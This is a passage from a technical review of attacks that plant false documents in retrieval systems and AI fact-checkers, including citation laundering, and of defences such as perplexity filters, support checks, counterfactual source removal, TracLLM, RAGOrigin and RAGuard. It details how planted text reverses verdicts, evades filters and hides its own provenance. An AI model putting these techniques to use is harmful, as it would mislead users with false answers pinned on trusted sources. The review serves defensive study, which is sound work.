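| o1-mini | 40–55% | 59–66% | 14–24% | 8–19% |
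| Llama 3.3 70B | 43–58% | 73–85% | 31–50% | 14–36% |

A single false passage was often enough to reverse a verdict. Wu and colleagues also report an average success rate of 86%, but that figure seems to come from tests that retrieved only five passages, all of which could be planted. The figures in the table are more relevant to a system that also retrieves genuine evidence.

Planted instructions succeeded much less often than false evidence, and adding more of them usually lowered the success rate. But the instructions were simple and the models have since been replaced, so the results are weak evidence of how current judges would handle more careful ones. Planted passages that dismiss the opposing evidence as outdated worked better than instructions. One such passage reversed 50% of GPT-4o's verdicts on the science set, about the same as ADMIT's 48%, but only 16% on the general set, where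 ADMIT reversed 44%.

Several defences failed against ADMIT. Perplexity didn't separate the planted passages from clean ones, and a fake-news classifier labelled nearly all of them as real. Wu and colleagues also had the model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote, which substantially raised the attack's success rate on some sets. This is probably because every planted passage states a clear verdict, while an honest one may address only part of the claim. Grouping the passages and scoring each group worked better but didn't stop the attack. The attack also succeeded against an agent that searches in several steps, on 37–65% of claims with few planted passages and on 88–94% with more.

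### A checker trained on contaminated evidence

Planted text can also affect a checker during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) planted five short false sentences for every training claim in two sets of real-world claims. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, which has six. They then trained a small classifier on the contaminated evidence and tested it on clean evidence. The results therefore measure the damage from poisoned training data, not how a well-trained checker would react to a false page.

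The damage was much greater on LIAR-RAW than on RAWFC. Averaged over five training runs, F1 fell by about 7% on RAWFC (from 0.556 to 0.519 with one search model and from 0.574 to 0.533 with another) and by about half on LIAR-RAW (from 0.271 to 0.140 and from 0.266 to 0.133). The LIAR-RAW classifier was weak to begin with, and with six verdicts a small change is enough to move a claim into the next category.

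Qazi and colleagues also propose a filter, GLAD, which keeps the ten of 20 retrieved sentences that are most similar to the others in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70–86% of the planted sentences, but discarding ten sentences at random would remove about 50%. The filter recovered 73–80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW and made no measurable difference on clean evidence. On RAWFC the loss was too small to measure recovery reliably (the estimates are 72% and 139%). An earlier filter, RAGDefender, had a reported detection rate of 94% on text from token searches but caught only 27–38% of these fluent sentences.

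The attacker in this study didn't know about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who did could copy the vocabulary of the honest evidence, and they call testing this the most pressing next step. Support checkers are also at risk, because an operator who trains one on text from the open web may be training it on planted text.

### How much honest evidence is enough?

A support check passes an answer that matches its source, even if the source is false, so it matters how often accurate documents keep the model from following a false one. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured this using health questions with established answers, 22 about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. They used web documents that human assessors had rated as helpful or harmful, and added six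 kinds of false document written by language models. The most damaging kind, which they call "Liar", is written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the questions about other treatments. The users' wording already leaned towards the correct answer, so these are favourable conditions.

| Text given to the model | Answers that agree with the medical evidence |
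|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% |
| One Liar document | 1.7% |
| One helpful document, then one Liar document | 39.1% |
| One Liar document, then one helpful document | 45.0% |
| Eight helpful passages and two Liar passages | 100% |
| Two helpful passages and eight Liar passages | 4.35% |

Adding one accurate document alongside one false document helped a great deal, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. The model would have done much better with no documents. A large majority of accurate documents did protect the answer, but the percentages for the mixed pools suggest that they cover only about 23 questions, so 4.35% would be a single correct answer. A language model classified the answers, and a second model's classifications closely matched.

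Liar documents did more damage than human-written misinformation. With neutrally worded questions, one harmful web document reduced GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 88.9% to 37.7%, and a Liar document reduced it to 4.4%. GPT-5 did no better against Liar documents (2.6%). Both models did better against false documents about COVID-19, answering 19.2% and 31.1% of questions correctly after a Liar document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more effort into training against pandemic misinformation.

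In the experiments above, the researchers chose the mix of documents. When they instead had a ranking model pick the ten best passages from the whole collection, 92–94% of its picks were machine-written and false. The collection was already skewed, with six such documents for every helpful one, or more than three quarters of the total. In a real collection, false documents would normally make up a much smaller share, but *PoisonedRAG* showed that their share of the retrieved passages is what matters.

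### Comparing the sources with one another

An operator could respond to these attacks by comparing sources. The system retrieves several documents on the same question and accepts a claim only if most of them agree on it. Similarly, GLAD treats the largest group of similar sentences as the honest one, and ReliabilityRAG combines agreement between documents with other signals.

This approach assumes that accurate documents outnumber false ones in the search results. If each of five retrieved documents had an independent 90% chance of being accurate, most of them would be accurate 99% of the time. If each had a 60% chance, this would fall to 68%. But planted documents aren't independent, because an attacker who can publish one page can often publish five that agree. Counting separate publishers is therefore much more useful than counting documents.

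Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, give some evidence from software security, where AI agents look up public articles about vulnerabilities. They planted a single false article at a time. Retrieving and comparing several articles made the agent substantially less likely to adopt the false claim, but only when a correct article was also available. Otherwise, the search could only return more weak evidence.

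Another remedy was to instruct the agent to separate claims it could verify from ones it could not. In all five cases tested, the share of false claims it adopted fell from 100% to zero or almost zero. In these cases the agent had program code to consult instead. A chatbot answering a question about a date usually has nothing comparable, so it could warn the reader that the date is unconfirmed but couldn't supply the right one.

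### Giving more weight to some publishers

Since a support check treats all publishers alike, an operator might weight sources by who published them. Mochizuki and colleagues rank sites by how hard it is to publish on them. Social platforms and personal sites are the easiest, news organisations and companies come next because they have editors, and universities and governments are the hardest. The researchers put the political parties' own sites in separate categories.

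The reported overall figure of about 30% for citations to the sites that are easiest to publish on is misleading, because it matches only Gemini's answers about American parties (30.9%). For Japanese parties, the share was 19.9% with Gemini and 7.2% with GPT-5. The share also varied by party. For two small American parties, the Libertarian Party and the Constitution Party, Gemini and Claude took around 40% of their citations from such sites, while GPT-5 took more than 90% from the parties' own sites. An attacker's chances may therefore depend heavily on which search assistant people use.

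Weighting by publisher can work even when most pages on the web are dishonest, provided that nearly all pages from the favoured publishers are honest and at least one of them covers the question. Neither condition is guaranteed. The ranking measures how hard it is to write to a site, and a party's own site can be hard for outsiders to change and still flatter the party. Web addresses also change owners. Qazi and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could insert content into widely used data collections for less than $60, partly by buying expired addresses.

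The system also needs reliable information about who published a page. ADMIT's false passages can name a well-known news agency in their text, so the system should take the publisher from the web address. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested text alone, without the publisher and date information that real fact-checkers use, and the attack might succeed less often against a system that uses it. But trusting well-known publishers gives attackers more reason to attempt citation laundering, which attaches a false claim to a trusted publisher's name.

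### Checking against a separate collection

The operator could also check important claims against a second collection that the attacker can't write to, such as a licensed encyclopaedia or a company's approved manuals. This would work even if every document in the first search were false, but the second collection must cover the question and be almost entirely accurate on it. If the encyclopaedia gives 1874 for the lighthouse, the planted date fails the check. If the encyclopaedia has no entry for the lighthouse, the check returns "no evidence" for the planted date, as it would for the true one.

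The two collections must also be independent. A saved copy of Wikipedia, for example, may contain an edit that an attacker made just before the copy was made, another method that Carlini and colleagues described. If the false web page and the entry in the second collection both come from that edit, their agreement is not evidence that the claim is true.

What a model learned in training can serve as a rough substitute for a second document collection. In the health study, GPT-4.1 answered most questions correctly without documents, then changed its correct answers when given one false document. A system could have the model answer first without documents and then with them, and flag any conflict between the two answers. This would also flag many legitimate updates, and it helps little with recent events. Park and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false articles about 11 real vulnerabilities.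 The model rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities, but accepted the false claims about seven of the eight that became public after its training data ended.

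## Can a false answer be pinned on a trusted source?

In citation laundering, a model takes a false answer from a planted document but cites a trusted source that doesn't support it. For example, it might take a lighthouse's false date, 1847, from a planted page and cite an encyclopaedia that gives 1874.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has listed manipulated citations since March 2025 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry covers wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations to data the attacker supplied. Laundering produces a wrong citation, which a support check should usually catch.

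*CiteShade* (Guo, September 2026), a single-author preprint, tests both defences against laundering and concludes that neither is sufficient, but its experiments support only part of this conclusion.

### One planted source among three

Guo took 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Most questions in these sets require combining facts from several sources. One question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality (they did). Each question came with three fixed sources. Two were genuine and contained evidence for the correct answer, and the attacker replaced the third. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular false answer and cite one of the genuine sources for it.

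Six small open models (roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters) answered the questions. The main attack used fluent, encyclopaedia-style text that stated the false answer and named the trusted source but contained no instruction. Guo chose texts that worked on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and reused them on the other five. For comparison, Guo tested short formulaic statements and texts with an explicit instruction.

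On MultiModalQA, the main attack raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers that contained the attacker's false answer from 1% to 68%. Only 13% of answers both contained the false answer and cited the trusted source. The figure falls to 5% when counting only those in which the planted source also had the most influence on the answer, by Guo's measure.

The 68% that Guo calls a "wrong-answer rate" counts only one particular wrong answer per question. Without any attack, this model answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

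| Model | Trusted source cited, no attack | Attacker's answer | Laundered (MultiModalQA) | Laundered (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 49% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 38% |

The second and third columns are for MultiModalQA. An answer counts as laundered if it contains the false answer and cites the trusted source. Guo also reports a laundering rate of 84%, but that was for Gemma-4-E4B responding to an explicit instruction.

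Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the trusted source in 25% of its answers both with and without the main attack. If the false answer and the citation had occurred independently, 17% of answers would have had both (0.68 × 0.25), slightly more than the observed 13%. Much of the laundering on this model may therefore come from how often it cites the trusted source anyway. But Gemma-4-E4B's citations of the trusted source rose from 36% to 69% under the attack, so the planted text does seem to have steered them.

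Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. A model that almost never cites can't launder, as Qwen2-VL-2B shows, but the other five models give little support for a general trend. Among those five, Gemma-4-E4B had the second-lowest citation rate before the attack but the highest laundering rate under it, while Qwen3-8B had the second-highest citation rate but the lowest laundering rate.

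The HotpotQA figures also need correcting for matches the attack did not cause. Guo counts any output that contains the false answer, even one that denies it. By this method, Qwen3-8B "laundered" 13% of its answers with no attack, so the attack added only six percentage points.

The order of the sources also affected the results. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the second source four times as often as the first. For five types of short planted text, moving the trusted source from first to second place raised the laundering rate from 0–6% to 6–13%. Guo's stated assumptions don't allow the attacker to reorder the sources, but the main results all use the order that favours the attack. An operator could reduce this advantage by shuffling the sources before each answer.

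Fixing the three sources also guarantees that the planted one reaches the model. Guo tested retrieval separately and found that the fluent texts ranked in the top five for 97% of questions. The test collection held only about 500 documents, but Zou and colleagues had already shown that planted texts can reach the top five among millions.

### Did perplexity filtering fail?

Guo measured perplexity with the model under attack.

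| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 10.3 |
| Fluent false text | 12.2 |
| Fluent false text that names the trusted source | 12.2 |
| The same, chosen because it worked on the model | 14.7 |
| Short false statement | 23.3 |
| Short text with an instruction | 84.1 |
| Short text that names the trusted source | 183.4 |

Guo concludes that a perplexity filter easily removes the short texts but can't separate the fluent ones from clean text, citing a perplexity of 12.2. But the main attack uses the texts that Guo had tested on the model, and their perplexity is 14.7, which is 43% higher than that of clean text.

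Guo also places the fluent texts inside a "natural corpus range" of 10.3 to 14.7. The lower end is the only value given for clean text and the upper end equals the attack's own score, so the range is not good evidence that the attack looks normal.

Whether a filter could separate the texts depends on how much their scores vary, and Guo reports only single values, without standard deviations, AUC or error rates. The scores of Qian's clean passages had a standard deviation of about 45% of their mean. If Guo's clean scores varied as much and were roughly normally distributed, a limit of 14.7 would wrongly flag about 17% of clean texts and catch perhaps half of the planted ones. If the standard deviation were only 1, the same limit would flag almost no clean text. The wider spread is more likely, since other fluent attacks have also evaded the filter. Guo's verdict is therefore probably right,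 but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The test also covered only whole texts. A short text that names the trusted source has a perplexity of 183.4 on its own, but adding such a sentence to a fluent document left the document's perplexity at 12.2. A filter that scores short windows of text might flag that sentence, but short texts tend to have high perplexity anyway, so it could also raise many false alarms.

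### Did support checking fail?

For the support check, a separate language model judged whether each cited source supported the claim. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA.

| Planted text | Answers with a citation | Rejected | Laundered answers | Laundered answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 29 | 0 | – |
| Short false statement | 44 | 29 | 5 | 4 |
| Explicit instruction | 47 | 31 | 13 | 12 |
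| Main attack | 46 | 37 | 13 | 11 |

The check rejected most of the laundered answers, but it also rejected 29 of the 49 answers (59%) from the run with no attack, which is too many for the check to be usable. It was only about 1.4 times as likely to reject a laundered answer from the main attack as a clean one, so a rejection is weak evidence of laundering.

The 59% probably overstates the rate of false alarms, though. Guo treats all 49 clean citations as legitimate, but the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without an attack, and a genuine source will often fail to support a wrong answer. Some of the 29 rejections were therefore probably correct, but Guo reports no human labels that would show how many.

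The check may have caused other false alarms because it compares a claim with one cited source at a time, while most of the questions need facts from more than one source. Joining all the sources cited for a claim, as ALCE does, would avoid some of these false alarms.

According to Guo, the errors were concentrated in sentences such as "this information is from [S2]". Guo argues that skipping these sentences would help the attacker, because the planted text contains one and the model may copy it. But the checker could still test the citation by attaching it to the preceding claim.

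Guo also objects more generally that support checks examine only the cited source, so they can show that this source doesn't support a claim but not where the claim came from. This is true, so a support check can't tell laundering from an honest mistake, but an operator can withhold the claim without knowing which it is. Under Guo's definition, an answer is laundered only if the trusted source contains no evidence for it, so a perfect support check would reject every laundered answer.

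The experiment therefore shows only that one checker was unusable on one weak model's answers. A different checker might have given a very different result, since the checkers compared earlier wrongly rejected anywhere from 10% to 75% of supported claims.

Even if a check always detected that the trusted source does not support the false answer, the operator would still have to decide what to do with that answer. If the system looks for a source that does support it, it will probably find the one the attacker planted. The false answer will then pass the check and reach the reader, citing the planted source instead of the trusted one.

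### Removing each source in turn

Guo's alternative is a counterfactual source check, which estimates how much each source changed the answer. The system runs the model with all k sources, then once more with each source removed, for a total of k + 1 passes. The influence of source i is

Δ_i = KL(p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S without S_i))

where Q is the question, S is the set of sources and p gives the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/R(x)). The check adds up the divergence over all the tokens of the answer except the citation markers.

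For an answer that cites source b, the "causal citation gap" is

CCG = max_i Δ_i − Δ_b

The gap is zero if the cited source has the most influence. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system flags the answer, removes the most influential source and generates a new answer.

Suppose the search returns the planted page about the lighthouse, the encyclopaedia entry and a travel guide, and the model answers "built in 1847" and cites the encyclopaedia. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume 1847 and 1874 are the only possible years.

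- With all three sources, the probability of 1847 is 0.9. Without the planted page it falls to 0.05, so that page's influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38.
- Without the encyclopaedia, the probability rises to 0.95, which gives an influence of 0.02.
- Without the travel guide, nothing changes, so its influence is 0.

The gap is 2.38 − 0.02 = 2.36. The system flags the answer, removes the planted page, and will probably answer 1874 on the second attempt.

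Now suppose the answer is "built of granite in 1847", and only the encyclopaedia mentions granite. If removing the encyclopaedia lowers the probability of "granite" from 0.9 to 0.02, its influence rises by 3.20, to a total of 3.22. That makes it the most influential source, so the gap is zero and the false date passes the check.

Something similar probably happened in the main attack. The cited source had the most influence in seven of the 13 laundered answers, the planted source in five, and the remaining source in one. Guo classes the citations in those seven answers as honest, which accounts for most of the fall in the laundering rate from 13% to 5%. But the cited source generally contained no evidence for the false answer, and the model almost never gave that answer without the planted text. The 5% therefore seems to understate how often the planted text was responsible.

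Guo's abstract states that the malicious source was the cause "in every measured case". That claim rests on a narrower measure, the drop in the probability of the attacker's specific answer when each source is removed. By this measure, the planted source ranked highest in all 20 cases for each of five simpler attacks. Guo doesn't report this measure for the main attack.

### How well did the counterfactual check work?

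Guo set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps in clean answers, which was zero for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA.

| Planted text | Laundered answers flagged | False-positive rate | Laundering rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 10 of 13 (77%) | 6% | 13% → 3% |
| Main attack | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15% | 13% → 7% |
| Short false statement | 2 of 6 (33%) | 11% | 6% → 4% |

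The check missed seven answers from the main attack. The gap was zero in all seven, so no threshold on this measure could separate them from honest answers. The samples are also very small, so the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, running from about 50% to 92% with an instruction and from 23% to 71% for the main attack.

The false-positive rates look slightly too low. They match 3 of 47 and 7 of 46 answers with a citation, but those totals include the 13 laundered answers, which can't be false alarms. Without them, the rates would be about 9% for the instruction and 21% for the main attack. However, a false alarm does less damage here than in a support check, because the system answers again instead of deleting the claim. Accuracy on clean questions stayed at 46%, and about 40% of flagged answers became correct after the repair.

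The check takes four passes instead of one with three sources and would take 11 with ten, although the passes can run at the same time. A faster version, which skips some of the removals, found only 6 of the 13 answers laundered by instruction and 5 of the 13 from the main attack. The check also needs the model's full probability distribution at each token, which operators who use a commercial model through an API usually can't get. They would have to estimate the influence with another model.

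The method worked about as well for the same model on HotpotQA, with recall of 44–50%, but transferred poorly to models that cite more readily. The 95th percentile of the clean gap was 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B. Thresholds set at those values caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero produced false-positive rates of 28–45%. Guo explains that even without an attack, these models often cite sources that didn't drive their answers, the post-rationalization described by Wallat and colleagues.

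The questions may also contribute to these large gaps. If an answer needs two genuine sources and cites the less influential one, its gap is positive even though the citation is reasonable. Longer answers can also have larger gaps because the check sums influence over all tokens.

Guo then tested an attacker who knew about the check and changed the planted text to quote the trusted source, which made that source more influential. The check's recall hardly changed (43%, compared with 46%), but the model cited the trusted source more often, and the laundering rate rose from 13% to 21%. The check reduced it to 12%, almost the same rate as the original attack without the check.

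### When several sources lead to the same answer

Guo assumes an attacker who controls only one source, which suits a method that removes one source at a time. But PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, and any one of them alone may be enough to produce the false answer.

Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.95 with two planted texts, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. Removing one text lowers the probability by only 0.01, so each seems to have almost no influence. The counterfactual check may then pass the answer. If it does flag the answer, it removes one text, and the model gives the same false answer using the other.

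Removal has a different problem when an answer depends on two sources together. Suppose one source states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing either source eliminates the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie, so both get a high score. If one source is planted and the other is trusted, their scores may be nearly equal, and the check can't identify which one is false.

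In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how badly removal does when any one of several texts is enough to produce the false answer. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question, retrieved 50 passages, and had each method name the five passages most responsible for the false answer. The answering model was Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of planted texts that each method found.

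| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each passage in turn | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 |
| Ask the model which passages it used | 74% | 68% | 62% | about 1 |
| Test each passage alone | 87% | 77% | 76% | about 2 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 96–144 |

TracLLM combines the scores from several methods. One is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding a passage over many possible orders. In the example with two planted texts, whichever text is added first raises the probability by 0.92 and the other raises it by 0.01. Each text therefore averages 0.465, compared with 0.01 when it is scored by removal. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the increases, because a passage that matters greatly in a few combinations can otherwise get a low score.

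To save time, TracLLM scores groups of passages before individual ones. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats this until each group contains one passage. The search still took 96 to 144 seconds per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors, and up to 645 seconds for long documents. That is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for a chatbot that has to check every answer.

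Testing each passage alone was almost as accurate in this experiment and far faster. It often fails when an attack is split between two planted texts that must work together. In a test of this with GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the planted texts in a RAG system and 14% of injected instructions in long documents, while TracLLM found 91% and 95%. An operator who expects several copies of the same falsehood could still use the faster method.

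TracLLM also flags harmless passages. It always returned five passages, so at least four were harmless when a question had only one planted text. With three planted texts, removing all five passages still cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% measured with no attack.

Asking a model which passages it used takes little compute, and GPT-4o identified 78–88% of the planted texts this way. When the planted texts also contained an instruction not to cite them, the share fell to 37–55%. An attacker can therefore hide the source of a false answer from a method that relies on the model's own citations. TracLLM doesn't use those citations, but it also doesn't compare its results with them. To detect a false answer pinned on a trusted source, an operator would have to check whether the cited source is among the passages TracLLM identifies.

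### Tracing an error that someone has reported

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a faster method that starts from a wrong answer a user has reported. The paper calls the task responsibility attribution. RAGOrigin searches beyond the passages the model received, because other planted texts may rank just below them and would replace them once the operator removed the top ones.

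RAGOrigin ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the model one small batch of passages at a time. It stops when half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer, which typically leaves a few dozen candidates. It then scores each candidate on three signals:

- how similar its embedding is to that of the question;
- how well a language model can predict the question from the passage;
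- how well the language model can predict the wrong answer from the question and the passage.

The method puts the signals on a common scale, averages them and splits the candidates into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average score as poisoned, so the operator doesn't need to set a threshold.

In tests with nine attacks on each of five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates and missed almost none of the planted texts. Removing the flagged texts cut every attack's success rate to 1% or less. Tracing an answer took about two seconds on eight graphics processors.

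Zhang and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter whose limit was the highest score among 1,000 clean texts. On Natural Questions, it missed essentially every planted text from all nine attacks. On HotpotQA, it caught nearly all the texts from three attacks and 80% from a fourth. This limit is very lenient, so the results are weak evidence of how a filter with a percentile limit would perform.

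RAGOrigin scores each passage alone, so five copies of a falsehood can all get high scores, which avoids the main problem with removal. A falsehood divided between two documents could be harder to trace, since neither document alone would make the wrong answer likely. The two-cluster split also labels some passages as poisoned even if the model just made a mistake, so the operator needs separate evidence of an attack.

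RAGOrigin runs only after someone has noticed that an answer is wrong. Laundering makes that less likely, because a reader who trusts the encyclopaedia has little reason to open the link and find the date 1874. A support check could flag the answer instead, and RAGOrigin could then look for the planted page, provided that the check doesn't also flag a large share of the answers the attack didn't affect.

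## How are several detectors combined?

Perplexity filters miss fluent falsehoods and support checks miss false sources, so an operator might combine signals from several detectors into one verdict, hoping to close these gaps. The accuracy of the combined detector depends on the rule that combines the signals and on whether the detectors miss the same documents.

### The arithmetic of combining

Suppose detector A misses 20% of planted documents, detector B misses 50%, and each wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The operator can remove a document if either detector flags it (the "any" rule) or only if both do (the "all" rule).

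| Rule | Error | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Planted documents missed | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Any | Clean documents flagged | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |
| All | Planted documents missed | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| All | Clean documents flagged | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

Under the "any" rule, a planted document survives only if both detectors miss it. If the misses are independent, that happens to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of planted documents. But if B misses every document that A misses, the pair misses 20%, and B adds only false alarms. This can easily happen, since two detectors that both look for odd wording tend to miss the same fluent documents.

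False alarms also accumulate under the "any" rule. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean documents and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. Five such detectors would flag about 23%.

The "all" rule would wrongly flag two or three passages in a set of 1,000 mostly clean ones, compared with about 97 under the "any" rule. But it also misses more attacks, because an attacker needs to evade only one detector.

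A weighted score adds the signals and compares the total with a limit. It can catch a document that looks slightly suspicious in several ways, but normal values on some signals can cancel out a highly suspicious value on another. A cascade runs the detectors in order, usually starting with the one that needs the least computation. If the second detector checks only documents the first has flagged, the cascade flags a document only when both do, as under the "all" rule. If the second checks only documents the first has passed, the cascade flags a document when either does, as under the "any" rule. Both versions take less computation than running every detector on every document. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how to weigh the signals, so it works best on attacks that resemble those examples.

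### RAGuard: three filters and an "any" rule

The method of Cheng and colleagues, called RAGuard, is the closest of these systems to an ordinary perplexity filter. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five and splits each passage R into two halves. With f as the average negative log-probability under GPT-2 (perplexity without the final exponential), it calculates three scores:

- the perplexity difference, PD = f(first half) − f(second half);
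- the perplexity maximum, PM = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half);
- the text similarity, TS = the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage.

RAGuard removes a passage if its PD falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the range for a random sample of 1,000 texts, or if its PM or TS falls in the highest 2.5%.

For example, if the halves of a passage have perplexities of 400 and 12, their f values are 5.99 and 2.48. PD is then 3.51, a large gap, although the perplexity of the whole passage is only about 69. If both halves have a perplexity of 400, PD is zero, but PM is still 5.99 and can trigger the filter. The similarity rule is meant to catch fluent texts, because an attacker who wants a text to rank highly may make it resemble the question more closely than legitimate passages do.

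Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on five collections, planting five texts per question. A language model had made two of the collections by rewriting the others. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, an ordinary perplexity filter missed 41% of the planted texts and flagged 70% of the clean ones. A windowed filter missed 29% of the planted texts and flagged 20% of the clean ones, while RAGuard missed 3.8% and flagged 2.8%. Across all five collections and four kinds of attack, RAGuard missed between 0.1% and 8.5% of planted texts, and GPT-3.5 answered at least 97% of the questions correctly.

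The paper also reports "detection accuracy", which it defines as the share of all texts classified correctly. But in nearly every row this figure equals one minus the miss rate, so it is recall and does not reflect false alarms.

### Do RAGuard's results fit its rule?

Cheng and colleagues also tested parts of RAGuard separately. These are the results for PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO.

| Filters used | Planted texts caught | Clean texts flagged |
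|---|---|---|
| PD and PM | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| TS | 20.2% | 13.5% |
| PD and TS | 94.1% | 46.0% |
| PM and TS | 92.0% | 17.4% |
| All three (RAGuard) | 92.4% | 3.9% |

Under an "any" rule, adding a filter can only add flags, so RAGuard should flag at least as many clean texts as any of its parts. But it flags 3.9%, while the similarity filter alone flags 13.5% and the combination of PD and TS flags 46%, so these numbers can't all be right under that rule.

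The reported catch rates are also inconsistent. The two perplexity filters catch 65.0% of planted texts and the similarity filter catches 20.2%. Even if the filters never caught the same text, all three together could catch at most 85.2%, but the paper reports 92.4%. The tests may have used different settings that the paper doesn't mention, or the program may not follow the published rule. Readers would be unwise to rely on RAGuard's low error rates until someone reproduces the results.

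RAGuard's similarity filter should also remove practically every text the search returns. It removes texts whose similarity to the question is above the 97.5th percentile for random texts. In a collection of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 would be above that limit. The search returns the 15 texts most similar to the question, so practically all of them should be above it too, whether clean or planted. RAGuard would then remove all 15, search again for 30, and remove those as well.

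The reported similarity filter flagged only 4.7% of clean texts on Natural Questions. A similarity limit based on random passages would flag many more, even with a different embedding model, because passages about the subject of a question are far more similar to it than random ones. A more sensible limit would come from passages that the search returned for other questions, which would show how similar a clean search result normally is.

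Cheng and colleagues also tried two attacks meant to evade RAGuard. In one, GPT-4 wrote texts in ordinary prose, and RAGuard missed 4.3–7.7% of them. In the other, people rewrote the planted texts by hand, and RAGuard missed only 0.8–2.3%. The researchers did not adjust the texts in either attack to the three limits. The GPT-4 attack is also a weak test because PoisonedRAG already produces its texts in a similar way. Oddly, RAGuard caught a larger share of the rewritten texts than of the originals, although careful human prose should be harder for the perplexity filters to detect.

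### RAGuard's accuracy guarantee

The paper includes a theorem that is supposed to guarantee a minimum share of correct answers. Let ρ be the share of planted texts in the collection, β the share of planted texts that get past all three filters, and x = ρβ. The theorem assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its k passages are clean. If x is below 1/2, the share of correct answers is then at least

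1 − exp(−ck), where c = (1/3)(1/2 − x)² x.

The expression for c is largest at x = 1/6, where it equals 1/162. With five passages, the guarantee is never higher than 1 − exp(−5/162), or 3.0%. An operator would need about 373 passages for a guarantee of 90%. The guarantee also weakens as the filters improve, and it is zero with perfect filters (x = 0).

The table compares it with the binomial probability that at most two of the five passages are planted, calculated directly from the same assumptions.

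| x | Guarantee in the theorem (k = 5) | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1/6 | 3.0% | 96.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 83.7% |

The cause seems to be an algebra mistake. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of random events is to stray far from its mean. The proof's own definitions give c = (1/2 − x)² / (3x), with x in the denominator. Even the corrected formula is valid only for x of at least 1/4, because that form of the bound doesn't hold for larger deviations from the mean.

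Fixing the algebra would not make the guarantee useful, because two of its assumptions are unrealistic. One is that planted texts are as rare in the search results as in the collection. PoisonedRAG's 500 texts make up about 0.02% of the Natural Questions collection, but the attacker writes them to be retrieved, and five of them can take up a third of RAGuard's 15 search results. Any that survive the filters will probably also rank near the top, and so be among the five passages the model receives.

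The theorem also assumes that the three filters miss texts independently, because it multiplies their miss rates to get β. But PD and PM come from the same two perplexity scores, so a fluent text is likely to pass both. If each filter missed 30% of planted texts, β would be 2.7% if the misses were independent and 30% if all three filters missed the same texts.

Planted texts for the same question may also pass or fail together, especially if one language model wrote them all. With a miss rate of 3.8% and independent misses, at least three of five planted texts would pass for about one question in 2,000. If all five always passed or failed together, they would pass for one question in 26.

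### The Trust Index: a weighted score

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, present the Evaluation Agent, which combines a form of support checking with signs of poisoning but doesn't use perplexity. It gives each answer a Trust Index between 0 and 1:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is the factuality score. An entailment model compares the whole answer with each retrieved document, whether or not the answer cites it, and F summarises how strongly the documents support the answer. C measures how well the documents agree with one another. P is the estimated probability of poisoning, which comes from five signals:

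- wording typical of injected instructions or explicit contradictions;
- odd formatting, such as too many capital letters or repeated text;
- a contradiction between the two halves of a document;
- a contradiction between one document and another;
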